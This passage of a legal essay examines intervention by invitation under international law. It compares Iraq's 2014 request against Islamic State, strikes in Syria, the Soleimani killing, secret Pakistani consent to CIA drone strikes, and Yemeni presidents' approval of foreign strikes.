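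Negative equality is based on the Institut de droit international's 1975 resolution, under which other states should not send forces to either side in a civil war, or train or arm them. The resolution makes some allowance for counter-intervention, which is help to one side after another state has intervened for the other. Read literally, it would rule out the Iraq campaign and most of what Iraq asked for in June, because it covers weapons and training. It defines one kind of civil war as an attempt to overthrow a state's political order, which Islamic State was trying to do in Iraq, and Corten accepts that the definition can cover foreign terrorist groups. Islamic State's foreign recruits do not obviously make the campaign a permitted counter-intervention, because thousands of volunteers crossing a border are not a state's intervention. Some sources suggest that Islamic State had backing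 from, or from within, Saudi Arabia or Turkey, but the coalition did not base its case on that.

No state applied the strict 1975 rule to Iraq. Even Russia and Iran, which had no wish to help the United States, supported aid to the Iraqi government. The rule therefore either is not the law or has an exception for groups like Islamic State.

In 2015, Dapo Akande and Zachary Vermeer took the more radical view that states' justifications suggested any recognized government may invite foreign forces, whoever it is fighting. They noted that the British legal summary says without qualification that force is lawful if the territorial state consents, and mentions no special rule for civil wars. Other states' justifications were similarly broad. The International Court of Justice's remark in the Nicaragua case that intervention is "allowable" at a government's request also suggests this.

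Bannelier-Christakis thinks they read the documents too formally. She has argued since 2004 that the lawfulness of an intervention depends on its purpose. Foreign forces may not settle a purely internal struggle in a government's favor, but they may help it fight terrorism, rescue hostages, protect critical infrastructure, or combat drug smugglers and other criminals, among other aims. She says every state that intervened in Iraq gave two reasons, that the government had asked and that the enemy was a terrorist group. None claimed a right to take part in a civil war. She finds the same pattern in Mali in 2013, where France attacked three groups that the Security Council had labeled terrorist but said it would not act against the Tuareg, whose separatist movement was also fighting the government.

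Corten broadly agrees, but he prefers to ask about an intervention's "object and effects" rather than its "purpose", because an intervening state's real intentions are hard to prove. He also presumes that help to a government is lawful unless a challenger shows that it violates self-determination.

Iraq easily fits both the purpose-based view and the permissive view. It fits the first because the Security Council itself had listed Islamic State as a terrorist group. It fits the second because a government that believed it could lawfully bomb anyone its host asked it to bomb would still tell its parliament about the beheadings to win its support. The many references to terrorism therefore don't show that states thought the law required them. Britain's silence about civil wars is also weak evidence, since a lawyer writing a one-page summary has no reason to discuss a limit that nobody thinks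 applies. To separate the two views, we would need a case in which a government openly invited foreign forces to crush rebels whom other states did not regard as terrorists.

Russia's campaign in Syria from 2015 comes closer to such a test. The Syrian government had invited Russia, which bombed Islamic State but also, according to many states, the "moderate" opposition. Western and Arab states told Russia to stop attacking the opposition and concentrate on Islamic State. Their criticism supports Bannelier-Christakis and Corten, because on the permissive view Syria's invitation covered attacks on both groups. But the evidence is imperfect, because several of the states that complained were backing the same rebels, and Corten concedes that reports of serious violations of the law of war probably motivated some of the criticism. Still, Russia called its targets terrorists, which is consistent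 with a belief that the label mattered.

Corten's test has its own difficulty in Iraq. Whatever the coalition intended, its bombing helped an established government defeat an armed movement that had begun among its own citizens, which looks like the very effect he wants to prohibit. He answers that a terrorist group, especially one with many foreign members, cannot claim to express the will of a people, so defeating it takes no choice away from them. This may well be right about Islamic State, but the test then depends almost entirely on which groups are labelled terrorist, and governments apply that label freely. Syria, in its letters to the Security Council, called almost every group that opposed it terrorist.

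Bannelier-Christakis admits the danger and would rely, where possible, on the Security Council's own list. This is a sensible safeguard, and it makes Iraq a straightforward precedent for action against listed groups but a difficult one to extend to others. If a recognized government requests help against a group the Council has listed, the intervening state is legally safe on every view except the strictest. If the host government has only labelled local rebels "terrorists", the intervening state is relying on the permissive view, even if it does not admit this.

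### The Syrian border

Iraq could not consent to the bombing of Syria. The coalition nevertheless began strikes there on September 22, with Bahrain, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates taking part and Qatar providing support, according to the monitoring organization Security Council Report (2014).

The United States did rely on Iraq's letter, but added a reference to Syria. Al-Jaafari had complained of a "safe haven outside Iraq's borders" and, "for these reasons", reported his request for strikes on Islamic State's sites, without naming Syria. The US ambassador, Samantha Power, wrote in the *Letter dated 23 September 2014 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 2014) that Iraq had asked for strikes on sites and strongholds "in Syria". Corten objects that Iraq's letters do not mention strikes there. He is right about the words, but Power's reading is reasonable in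 context, because the only safe haven that al-Jaafari can have meant was across the Syrian border. Britain slightly complicates this reading, since two days later it cited the same sentence as Iraq's consent to strikes in Iraq.

The sentence can serve both uses if they are kept distinct. It is the host state's consent to strikes in Iraq, but for strikes in Syria it can only be a victim's request for help in defending itself. *Respect for state sovereignty*, an article on the episode, therefore finds that collective self-defense was the only legal ground Iraq could invoke for strikes in Syria. Because that ground had to justify force against Syria, which had not attacked Iraq, Power added that Syria was "unwilling or unable" to deal with Islamic State. She justified strikes on the Khorasan Group, an al-Qaeda cell in Syria, by citing threats to the United States and its allies, without relying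 on Iraq's request.

Several allies saw a legal difference between military action in Iraq and in Syria, and limited theirs to Iraq. Just Security's *Australia, France, Netherlands Express Legal Reservations about Airstrikes in Syria* collects their statements from September 2014. President Hollande of France said "we've been called in by the Iraqis, we're not called on in Syria", although his foreign minister soon said there was no legal obstacle to acting in Syria. Australia's prime minister called the legalities of acting in the two countries "quite different". The Netherlands saw no agreed legal mandate for action in Syria.

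Britain reported to the Security Council in November 2014 that it was acting in collective self-defense of Iraq (United Nations, 2014). Canada bombed a target in Syria in April 2015, and France and Australia sent letters about their own operations there that September, each citing Iraq's request from the year before. Iraq had not broadened its consent in the meantime, but these governments had become more willing to claim self-defense.

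The coalition could have had a form of Syrian consent. In August 2014 Damascus said that anyone, including Britain and the United States, was welcome to take action against Islamic State "with a prior full coordination with the Syrian government". The Western states did not want to be seen working with President Assad, so they ignored the offer. Some lawyers have suggested that Syria consented passively by tolerating the strikes for a year. Bannelier-Christakis allows that this theory might partly justify the strikes until September 2015, when Syria denounced them as a "flagrant violation" of its sovereignty. The argument is weak even for that first year, because Syria had offered permission on condition of coordination, which the coalition refused.

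### The killing of Soleimani

In January 2020, the limit on the purpose of Iraq's consent mattered more than the border. On January 3, an American drone strike near Baghdad airport killed Qassem Soleimani, who commanded the foreign operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis, the Iraqi deputy head of the Popular Mobilization Forces. This alliance of mostly Shia militias had fought Islamic State, and Iraqi law had made it part of the state's armed forces.

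Iraq had invited the Americans to fight Islamic State, and neither the Iranian general nor the senior Iraqi official killed in the American strike belonged to it. Iraq's prime minister, Adel Abdul Mahdi, protested that the strike breached the conditions on which American troops were in the country, and Iraq complained to the Security Council. The complaint was well founded. Al-Jaafari's letter had asked for help only against Islamic State, and that consent did not cover an attack on an Iranian general, still less on a senior official of Iraq's own forces. Uganda had made the same mistake when it claimed Congo's consent for an offensive against Congo's own army.

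The United States did not claim that Iraq had agreed to the strike. It reported the strike to the Security Council as self-defense, citing earlier attacks by Iran and by militias that Iran supported. Self-defense might justify the strike with respect to Iran, if those attacks were grave enough and the killing was necessary. But the missile landed in Iraq, which had not attacked the United States, so the United States needed a separate justification with respect to Iraq.

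On January 5 Iraq's parliament passed a resolution telling the government to cancel its request for the coalition's help and to end the presence of foreign troops. Most Kurdish and Sunni members stayed away. The resolution had little legal effect, although news of the vote led many people to think the Americans now had to leave. The government did not regard it as binding law. Because the government speaks for Iraq in dealings with other states, Iraq's consent would end when the prime minister or foreign minister withdrew it.

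It is less clear whether Abdul Mahdi withdrew Iraq's consent. He had resigned weeks before and was only a caretaker prime minister. He urged parliament to act, then asked Washington to send officials to arrange a troop withdrawal, which Washington declined to discuss. Under the Congo judgment, withdrawing consent requires no particular formality, so a plain order to leave would have been enough. A request to negotiate how the troops would leave falls short of that, and later Iraqi governments kept working with the coalition. The better view is that Iraq's consent to the fight against Islamic State survived, but had never covered the killing of Soleimani and al-Muhandis.

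### How the invitation ran out

Iraq and the United States ended the mission in stages. In 2021 they agreed that American forces would stop fighting in Iraq by the end of the year and stay on to advise and train. Obregón Fernández (2024), in *La solicitud de asistencia militar o intervención por invitación*, therefore dates the coalition's invited action in Iraq from 2014 to 2021. In September 2024 the two governments announced that the coalition's military mission in Iraq would end within a year. The coalition could support operations in Syria from Iraqi territory until September 2026, and after that each member would deal with Iraq under bilateral arrangements.

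Under that timetable, the coalition has had no agreed military mission in Iraq since September 2025, and no agreed use of Iraqi territory for operations in Syria since September 2026. The letters of 2014 would be a poor basis for a new strike, even one against Islamic State, because Iraq has since agreed to end the arrangement they began. An intervening state would need to show fresh consent or a current bilateral agreement that covers the use of force. A host can also limit its consent to a narrow purpose, as Iraq did in the 2024 plan when it agreed to the use of its bases for operations in Syria. Iraq had the authority to permit that use of its territory, but its consent did not make the operations lawful toward Syria.

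### A looser invitation in Nigeria

American strikes on militants in Nigeria's northwestern Sokoto State on December 25, 2025, followed the Iraqi model less closely. US Africa Command first said it had acted at the request of the Nigerian authorities. Nigeria's foreign ministry confirmed that its security cooperation with the United States had led to the strikes, and the foreign minister, Yusuf Tuggar, said President Bola Tinubu had approved them. The consent is hard to dispute because a recognized government publicly acknowledged it within a day.

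The limits of Nigeria's consent are less clear. Iraq had named its enemy and its aims in a public letter, whereas Nigeria confirmed its approval in statements and interviews after the strikes. The American and Nigerian governments also described the operation differently. President Trump presented it as a response to the killing of Christians, while Tuggar said it had nothing to do with religion. If the United States launched air strikes on another armed group in Nigeria and cited the same approval, outsiders would have no text to check that claim against.

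## Pakistan: private consent and public denial

For most of a decade, Pakistan's governments publicly condemned American drone strikes on their territory, while leaks and later admissions pointed to a private arrangement that allowed the strikes. Pakistan never sent the UN a letter like Iraq's. The CIA targeted al-Qaeda, the Taliban and allied groups, nearly always in the Federally Administered Tribal Areas, a semi-autonomous region on the Afghan border.

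The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, counted at least 430 strikes between June 2004 and July 2018. By March 2013 it estimated the strikes had killed between 2,536 and 3,577 people, including 411 to 884 civilians, according to the archive of Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. The United States said civilian deaths were typically in single digits each year. Pakistan told a UN investigator that it had confirmed 400 civilian deaths in all, Just Security reported.

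### What the two governments did and said

The first drone strike, on June 18, 2004, killed Nek Muhammad Wazir, a militant commander who had been fighting Pakistan's army. The army claimed responsibility. The New York Times reported years later that the CIA had killed him in exchange for access to the airspace over the tribal areas, where it could hunt its own enemies. By that account, Pakistan confined the drones to set zones, and its main intelligence service, the ISI, insisted on approving each strike.

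Pervez Musharraf, the general who ruled Pakistan until August 2008, admitted part of this after leaving power. In April 2013 he told CNN that his government had approved strikes on a few occasions, when the target was isolated and nobody else would be hurt. Ben Emmerson, a British barrister who was then the UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, thought the approval went further. Dawn's *Strong evidence Pakistan military approved US drone strikes UN report* quotes his finding that, from June 2004 to June 2008, senior military and intelligence officers actively approved strikes, and senior government figures at least acquiesced and sometimes approved.

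An elected government under Prime Minister Yousaf Raza Gilani took office in March 2008. That August the American ambassador reported to Washington that Gilani did not mind the strikes as long as they hit the right people. "We'll protest in the National Assembly and then ignore it," he said, according to her cable, which WikiLeaks later published. According to another leaked cable from 2008, the army chief, General Ashfaq Kayani, asked for more American drones over Pakistan, though he may have meant for surveillance rather than missile strikes.

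The CIA also flew drones from Shamsi, a desert airfield in the southwest that Pakistan had leased to the United Arab Emirates in 1992 for hunting trips. American forces used it from October 2001. Pakistan's military reportedly tried to distance itself by claiming that the airfield was Emirati territory (Deeks, 2013, *Consent to the Use of Force and International Law Supremacy*). In November 2011, after a NATO attack killed Pakistani soldiers at a border post, Pakistan ordered the Americans out, and they left in December.

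In April 2012, Pakistan's parliament adopted new terms for relations with the United States, demanding an end to drone strikes and declaring that any verbal agreements on national security would cease to have effect. In March 2013, Emmerson spent three days in Islamabad and met the foreign minister, Hina Rabbani Khar, among others. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that officials told him a search of government records had found no sign of consent to the strikes, but nobody from the army or the ISI met him. He then said that Pakistan's position was "quite clear" and that it did not consent, according to UN News' *International community must heed Pakistan's concerns over drones, says UN expert*.

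Two months later, in a case brought on behalf of victims' families, the Peshawar High Court held that the strikes were illegal and violated Pakistan's sovereignty. It ordered the government to make sure they stopped and take the matter to the UN Security Council.

In October 2013 the new prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, told President Obama in Washington that the strikes had to end. The same day, The Washington Post published leaked documents showing that the CIA and Pakistan's government had cooperated closely from 2007 to 2011. At the UN, Pakistan's ambassador denied that his government had ever given "explicit or implicit consent, approval or acquiescence", as quoted in Dawn's *Never approved drone strikes Pakistan tells UN*. According to the text published by the Pakistan Mission to the UN, he praised Emmerson's diligence in the same debate, although Emmerson had just reported strong evidence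 of consent.

### Can consent be secret?

Byrne's *Consent and the use of force* (2016) is the fullest legal study of this record. He concludes that consent must be clear and voluntary but need not be public, so Pakistan's secrecy did not by itself invalidate whatever it agreed to. The international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell argues instead that the host state must give "express, public consent". Byrne replies that he can find no such rule in any legal instrument or in customary law.

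Sikander Shah, who has written a book on the strikes in Pakistan, offers a better argument that consent should be public. The League of Nations tried to end secret treaties by requiring its members to register and publish their agreements, and Shah infers a general principle that makes secret consent legally doubtful. Byrne finds this persuasive within limits. But the League's rule covered treaties, so it applies to permission to use force only by analogy.

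Article 102 of the UN Charter is a milder version of the League's rule. A state may not invoke an unregistered treaty before any UN organ, but the treaty still binds the states that made it. It would therefore be odd to treat a secret permission more harshly than a secret treaty.

Byrne's evidence is less helpful than he suggests. He relies on Roberto Ago, who led the International Law Commission's early work on state responsibility and wrote that consent may be "expressed or tacit, explicit or implicit". That passage concerns how a state expresses consent, not whether the consent is public. States can keep an explicit written agreement secret, and a host can consent tacitly in public by letting foreign troops march through its capital without comment. Byrne's conclusion is still the better one, because the requirement that consent be clear protects the two states from misunderstanding each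 other, and they can be clear with each other in private.

### How could an outsider prove it?

Sean Murphy, another American international lawyer, thinks secrecy is a manageable problem because the intervening state could produce its evidence of consent in "whatever venue is necessary" if anyone brought a claim. Byrne finds this plausible in theory but too speculative to support a conclusion that Pakistan was still consenting when he wrote. The two positions are compatible. Murphy is right that a strike does not become unlawful because outsiders have not seen the permission. But other states have to judge the strike when it happens, and they have no reason to rely on evidence that may be produced in court later.

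Article 102 of the UN Charter also poses a problem for Murphy's plan. Deeks argues that consent to the use of force usually works as an international agreement. If she is right, an intervening state could not rely on an unregistered agreement before the International Court of Justice, which is a UN organ. To rely on the host state's consent there, it would have to argue that the consent was not a treaty.

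The public evidence of Pakistan's consent is good for the years up to 2011. Musharraf's admission is the strongest evidence, because he was describing his own decisions and had denied them for years. The cable on Gilani is one side's record of a conversation, but the ambassador was informing her own government and had no reason to expect publication. The airfield is weaker evidence than it looks, because American forces began using it weeks after the September 11 attacks, when they were fighting in Afghanistan. Its use proves consent to flights from Pakistan but not to missiles fired into Pakistan. The empty government files prove little either way, since a verbal agreement would not appear in them. Parliament presumably banned such agreements because it suspected that some existed.

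The evidence for the period after 2011 is much thinner and consists mainly of what Pakistan did not say.

### Can silence count?

In September 2012, The Wall Street Journal reported that about once a month the CIA faxed the ISI a notice of the areas where it planned to fly armed drones. The ISI used to acknowledge these notices without endorsing them. After the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, the ISI stopped replying but continued to clear the airspace. Deeks's *Consent as Concealment* explains that Washington took the cleared airspace and the lack of interference as tacit consent.

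This was a weak basis for a bombing campaign. A state can consent through conduct such as clearing airspace, but a government that opposed the strikes would also have reason to clear its airspace, to keep its own aircraft from colliding with the drones. The United States reportedly took similar precautions with Syria when it bombed Islamic State there, and it did not claim Syria's consent. The fact that Pakistan never shot a drone down is also weak evidence of consent, because a weaker state may decline to fight the United States without agreeing to its strikes.

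Pakistan was also protesting in parliament and at the UN while it left the faxed notices unanswered, and an intervening state cannot rely on its host's silence in one channel when the host is objecting in others. The notices could reasonably show that an earlier permission was still in use, much as Congo's toleration of Ugandan patrols did, but they could not create a permission or revive one that Pakistan had ended.

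Arnulf Lorca, a legal scholar, would go much further. He would have the law treat a host as consenting, whatever the host says, when it is willing to act against an armed group but too weak to do so. In exchange, the intervening state would accept strict conditions, such as paying for all harm to civilians and involving the host and local communities in choosing targets. Byrne objects that this takes the decision away from weaker states. The conditions are attractive, but the consent is a fiction. If the host's protest makes no difference, the intervening state is really relying on the disputed claim that it may act because the host is unable to.

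On May 2, 2011, American commandos flew by helicopter to Abbottabad, a garrison town far from the drone zones, and killed bin Laden. The United States neither sought Pakistan's consent nor told it about the raid beforehand, because American officials feared that someone would warn him. Deeks lists the raid among the very few operations of the Obama years that went ahead without some form of host-state consent. Nothing Pakistan had reportedly agreed to would have covered the raid, since permission for drones over the tribal areas does not extend to soldiers in a city. Gilani at first called bin Laden's death a great victory, but his praise could not supply consent afterwards, and the foreign ministry objected to what it called an unauthorized unilateral action. The United States therefore had to justify the raid as self-defense and explain why it could not leave the matter to Pakistan.

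### When the army agrees and the government objects

Many people assumed that Pakistan's generals had approved the strikes and its politicians had opposed them. In 2013 the blog emptywheel argued that the Obama administration could claim Pakistan's permission only by treating the military's consent as more legitimate than the politicians' objections. Murphy suggests that the army chief might have the power to consent. This realistically reflects who runs security policy in Pakistan, but Byrne points out that Murphy gives no legal support for it.

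Byrne argues that only the highest officials can consent to foreign force, which rules out an army chief acting on his own. In a 2014 draft, the International Law Association's committee on the use of force said that consent from military or intelligence services would not suffice. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in 2013 that when senior and junior officials disagree, the senior officials' view prevails. Airwars reported that Emmerson also believed only the elected government could express Pakistan's will, and that side deals with the army or the ISI were invalid.

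This rule is right, partly because if a general's consent were enough, an intervening state could seek out the most agreeable official and ignore the others. The United States also could not have claimed ignorance, because it knew that Pakistan's ministers were objecting. But a general may speak for the state if his superiors have authorized him, and this is easier to argue when ministers know of his arrangement and leave it in place.

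The rule does not help Pakistan much for the early years, because the army and the government were hardly separate. Musharraf was president throughout the period Emmerson examined, and he was also army chief until late 2007. A head of state can consent, and international law has not generally required him to have been elected. Emmerson's emphasis on democracy therefore fits the years after 2008 better than those before.

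After 2008, Gilani himself, as prime minister, both protested in public and privately told the ambassador to expect the protest and ignore it. His private words should prevail because he addressed them to the United States and used them to explain how to read his public ones. The Congo judgment does not contradict this. Kabila's public accusation ended Congo's consent without any formality, but nobody claimed that he had privately told Uganda to disregard it. An intervening state that relies on a private assurance still takes a risk, so it should check after each serious protest that the assurance holds. The unanswered faxes suggest that by late 2011 Washington was no longer getting that confirmation.

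Emmerson and Byrne disagree about when the consent ended. Emmerson thought it was over by April 2012 at the latest, when parliament adopted its resolution. Byrne dates the withdrawal to 2013, when Sharif called the strikes a violation of sovereignty. The resolution, like the Iraqi parliament's vote in 2020, could not end consent by itself. The Peshawar ruling could not either, although it bound Pakistan's government. The government had to take up parliament's demand, and it plainly had by March 2013, since it was telling a UN investigator that it did not consent. Emmerson's earlier date is defensible if the government had told Washington the same thing by April 2012.

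Whichever date is used, many strikes took place after any known consent had ended. Byrne counts at least 38 between Sharif's statement and September 2015. He found no suggestion that Sharif's government privately contradicted its public position, as Gilani's had, so the United States needed to justify those strikes as self-defense.

Murphy and Byrne also disagree about whether Islamabad controlled the tribal areas well enough to consent for them. Murphy thought the government might have lost that power because of the insurgency there. Byrne thinks it kept the power, because the constitution treats the region as part of Pakistan, gives it seats in parliament and lets the president make regulations for it. He also knows of no practice under which a government that controls most of a country loses the right to consent for the rest. Mali, for example, had lost control of its entire north when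 it invited France to intervene in 2013.

### What the secrecy cost

Other states could not judge the claim of consent, because neither government made it openly. A state that claims self-defense must report to the Security Council, and its letter usually gives some facts that others can dispute. In Deeks's account, consent lets the intervening state skip that report. The United States could leave unclear whether it was relying on Pakistan's permission, on self-defense or on both. She adds that this slows the development of the law, since states can hardly accept or reject a justification that nobody has presented to them.

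Pakistani voters could not hold Gilani to account for permission he denied giving, and the Obama administration did not officially acknowledge the drone program until 2012. Deeks worries that consent a government will not defend in public may not reflect what its people want. She also doubts that consent given to a partner as powerful as the United States is always voluntary, although dependence on that partner would not by itself amount to coercion in law.

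The limits of Pakistan's consent also stayed secret, and the limits of consent had decided much of the case against Uganda. Nobody outside the two governments knows which groups Pakistan agreed to let the CIA attack, or whether the CIA carried out some strikes after Pakistan withheld approval. Musharraf spoke of isolated targets and no collateral damage. If those were conditions of his consent, strikes that killed bystanders exceeded it even while it was in force. Amnesty International reported that in 2009 the Obama administration tried to win Pakistani support by giving President Asif Ali Zardari more say over targets. The choice of targets matters legally because the American claim of self-defense is weakest for militants who threatened only Pakistan, and consent may have been the only justification for attacking them.

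Secrecy can also hide the host's own operations. In February 2013 missiles struck the tribal areas twice. The New York Times reported that Pakistan itself might have been responsible, but Pakistan's military denied it. *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* (Deeks 2013) argues that a host known to tolerate American drone strikes can pass off its own attacks as American and so avoid explaining which rules it was following.

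Governments have reasons to keep such arrangements secret. Pakistan's ambassador told the UN that each strike raised the threat of reprisals by terrorists, and a government that admitted inviting the strikes would make itself a more obvious target. Advance publicity would also warn the people under attack. Sometimes the host will consent only in secret. Deeks considers a publicity requirement "doomed to fail" because states would reject it. She also observes that force used with consent may be more restrained than force used without it, so a rule that led hosts to refuse consent could leave their people worse off.

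These reasons justify hiding the time and place of the next strike. They are much less convincing as reasons to hide the agreement's existence for years, when newspapers reported the strikes every month and the militants knew who was bombing them. By then, the two governments were mainly hiding the agreement from Pakistani voters. A government could brief a parliamentary committee in private, or send the UN the short notice that the Institut de droit international recommends, without giving away a target.

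### Deeks's duty to inquire

Ashley Deeks, who teaches law at the University of Virginia, is concerned that secret consent can also harm people whom the host's own law protects. Her 2013 article starts from the rule that a state may normally rely on another state's consent without asking whether it complies with the host's law. The host cannot later cite its own law as an excuse for breaking the agreement.

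The exception is Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state may invoke a breach of its own law to invalidate its consent to a treaty only if the breach was manifest and concerned a rule "of fundamental importance" on the power to conclude treaties. A breach is manifest if it would be objectively evident to any state following normal practice and acting in good faith. The constitution of the Philippines, for example, allows foreign troops only under a treaty that the Senate has approved. If a president let them in by private letter, the Philippines would have a fair argument under Article 46 that its consent was invalid. But if its law also forbade the police to kill suspects without trial, and the president let a foreign air force do so, Article 46 would not help, because it covers only rules on who may conclude treaties and how, not limits on what the government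 may do to people.

Deeks then argues that this lets two governments evade the host's law together. The host's leaders get rid of a dangerous group by means they could not lawfully use themselves, and the intervening state doesn't have to ask about the law it is helping them avoid. She calls consent "unreconciled" when the intervening state has not checked it against the host's law. In her best-documented example, Italian officials reportedly allowed the CIA to kidnap a radical cleric, Abu Omar, on a street in Milan. An Italian court later convicted 23 Americans in their absence, because the officials' permission did not change Italian criminal law.

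She therefore proposes that a state may consent only to what it could lawfully do itself, and that the intervening state has a duty to inquire whether the host is staying within that limit. The intervening state would ask whether the host classifies the violence as armed conflict or a police matter and which of the host's laws apply, and would get confirmation that those laws permit the operation. It could accept any answer that a reasonable state could give, and it would not be liable for an honest mistake. If consent was its only justification, it would also have to follow the host's well-known laws during the operation, including the host's constitution and its treaties banning particular weapons.

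A state that failed to ask about the host's law and then broke it could not use the host's consent as a defense. Even the government that had invited the state, or a later one, could complain of an unlawful use of force. Deeks defends this result, which seems unfair to the foreign state, by arguing that consent should not protect a state that relied on it if it never reflected the will of the host's people.

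Her proposal has drawbacks, most of which she lists. Inquiries take time, and some operations cannot wait. The host may find the questions insulting. When states negotiated the Vienna Convention, the Swedish delegate remarked that one government could hardly tell another that its own law did not allow it to conclude a treaty. The host's law may be unclear, and a broad duty could unsettle many other agreements. The proposal also makes it harder to help states that protect rights well than states that protect them badly. The same problem existed within Pakistan, where an inquiry would have found fewer protections in the tribal areas than in Lahore, because the colonial regulations still in force there allowed the government to punish whole tribes for one person's crime and to remove entire villages.

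The most serious objection, from the Swiss judge and treaty-law scholar Luzius Wildhaber, is that a state that inquires will usually have to accept the interpretation of the officials whose authority is in question. If the American ambassador had asked Gilani in 2008 whether the strikes were lawful under Pakistani law, Gilani would presumably have said yes. Deeks concedes that the duty she proposes is not a perfect fix but thinks it would at least make both governments look at the law. That benefit is modest when the host's leaders are determined to conceal what they have agreed to.

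Asking Pakistan how it classified the fighting might have achieved more. Deeks notes that Pakistan described its own campaign in the tribal areas as law enforcement, although many outside observers thought it was an armed conflict. If Pakistan had given that answer to a formal American inquiry, it could have consented only to the force that police may use, unless the answer was unreasonable on the facts. To approve missile strikes, it would have had to admit that it was in an armed conflict. After May 2013, the United States would also have had to deal with the Peshawar ruling. Deeks would clearly count only famous rulings of a country's highest court, and the Peshawar court sits below Pakistan's Supreme Court. Still, an intervening state could hardly claim to have inquired in good faith if it ignored a judgment declaring the same strikes illegal.

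None of this is settled law. Deeks acknowledges that international law contains no express duty to inquire, and the International Court of Justice came close to rejecting one in 2002, when it held in a border case between Cameroon and Nigeria that states have no general obligation to keep themselves informed of one another's constitutional developments. Oona Hathaway, Rebecca Crootof and their co-authors later argued for a similar limit on consent but based it on the host's international obligations, which avoids this difficulty. Even if states adopted Deeks's rule, a state with a good claim of self-defense could lawfully intervene without any inquiry, because it would not need the host's consent. The duty would therefore matter most for strikes like the first one in 2004, which targeted a man Pakistan wanted dead.

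## Yemen: consent from governments without control

Pakistan's governments denied agreeing to American strikes, so the dispute there was mostly over what they had said in private. Yemen's presidents clearly agreed to foreign strikes, and one of them told a newspaper so. It is harder to say whether President Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi could still speak for the country in March 2015, when he invited neighboring states to bomb the Houthis, an armed movement from the north. By then he had lost the capital, Sanaa, and had resigned and then withdrawn his resignation. He was about to flee abroad. The Saudi-led coalition that responded to his invitation was still bombing in November 2026, in support of a government that has never been based in Sanaa.

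### Saleh's cover story

Ali Abdullah Saleh, who was president until 2012, let the United States attack al-Qaeda in Yemen and helped hide the attacks. On November 3, 2002, a CIA drone destroyed a car in Marib province, killing six men. One was Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, a suspect in the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole two years earlier. Yemeni officials at first blamed an accidental explosion. Within days Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defense secretary, praised the operation on television, and Saleh's government angrily complained about the publicity. That complaint is better evidence of consent than silence would have been.

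On December 17, 2009, American cruise missiles hit al-Majalah, a settlement in the southern province of Abyan. A Yemeni parliamentary inquiry found that the strike killed 41 civilians, including 14 women and 21 children, as well as 14 alleged militants. Saleh's government said that its own forces had carried out the attack.

Two weeks later Saleh met General David Petraeus, who commanded American forces in the region. "We'll continue saying the bombs are ours, not yours," Saleh said, according to an American cable that WikiLeaks published. His deputy prime minister, Rashad al-Alimi, joked that he had just lied to parliament about it. But Saleh would not let American soldiers into the area of operations. He thought cruise missiles were inaccurate and preferred that American aircraft wait out of sight and drop guided bombs when a target appeared.

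Nobody seriously doubted Saleh's authority to agree to this. He was head of state, he held the capital and other governments recognized him. Secrecy did not by itself invalidate his consent, just as it had not invalidated Pakistan's. His promise to "continue" the story suggests that the arrangement predated the meeting, so it probably covered al-Majalah. But his consent did not release the Americans from their duty to take precautions to spare the families living there, and the cover story made it harder to ask whether they had.

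### Hadi's approval

Hadi, Saleh's vice president, succeeded him in February 2012 after mass protests and an election with only one candidate. That September he told The Washington Post that he personally approved every American strike. Ahmed's *Rethinking Anti-Drone Legal Strategies* cites the interview as a reason Yemen's consent, unlike Pakistan's, was not disputed.

Approving each strike gives a host more control than standing permission, since the host can refuse a particular target. Case-by-case approval also makes the president answerable for every target he accepts. Ahmed wonders whether Yemen could have refused, given how much stronger the United States was. He may be right about the politics, but dependence alone is not legally coercion.

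In December 2013 a strike hit a wedding convoy in al-Bayda province and killed about a dozen people. Yemen's parliament voted a few days later to ban drone strikes, but the vote was not binding and the strikes continued. Like the Iraqi and Pakistani parliaments' resolutions, the vote could not withdraw the state's consent while President Hadi maintained it. Under Deeks's proposed duty to inquire, though, the United States would at least have had to ask whether Yemeni law still allowed Hadi to approve the strikes.

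*United States intervention in Yemen*, an online encyclopedia article, gives two tallies of civilians killed in the American campaign. New America, a think tank, counted 116 to 149, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 174 to 225.

### A president without a capital

The Houthis captured Sanaa in September 2014. In January 2015 they detained Hadi, his prime minister and members of the cabinet, and Hadi resigned on January 22. He escaped to the southern port of Aden a month later and withdrew his resignation.

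American drone strikes continued during the gap. Airwars records a strike in al-Bayda that killed at least three people, the second reported after the Houthis ousted the president and cabinet. A state's consent normally survives a change of government, so a standing permission from Saleh or Hadi might have covered these strikes. But Hadi had said he approved each strike himself. If each strike did need approval, someone had to approve those of early 2015, when Hadi had resigned and was under house arrest. In that case, unless he or another authorized official secretly gave permission, the United States needed to justify the strikes as self-defense.

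Hadi's defenders have a good argument that his resignation never took effect. Yemen's constitution required parliament to accept it, which parliament never did, and he had submitted it while armed men controlled the capital. Their case is weaker on his term of office. Voters had elected him for a two-year transition, which a national conference extended by a year in early 2014, so his opponents could argue that his mandate ran out in February 2015. His supporters replied that the transition agreement kept him in office until voters chose a successor.

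### The request of March 2015

Hadi wrote to the rulers of the six Gulf monarchies on March 24, as Houthi forces were advancing on Aden. The United Nations' *Identical letters dated 26 March 2015 from the Permanent Representative of Qatar* (2015) contains the text. He asked for support "in every form", including military intervention, to protect Yemen from the Houthis, repel the expected attack on Aden and other southern cities, and help Yemen confront al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates replied that they had decided to respond. Oman, the sixth monarchy, did not sign the reply. The bombing began on March 26, while Hadi was on his way to exile in Riyadh.

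Hadi therefore made the request before the intervention began and while he was still in Yemen. Only his continued consent came from exile. That matters because the campaign went on for years while he lived in Riyadh as a guest of Saudi Arabia, which was leading it.

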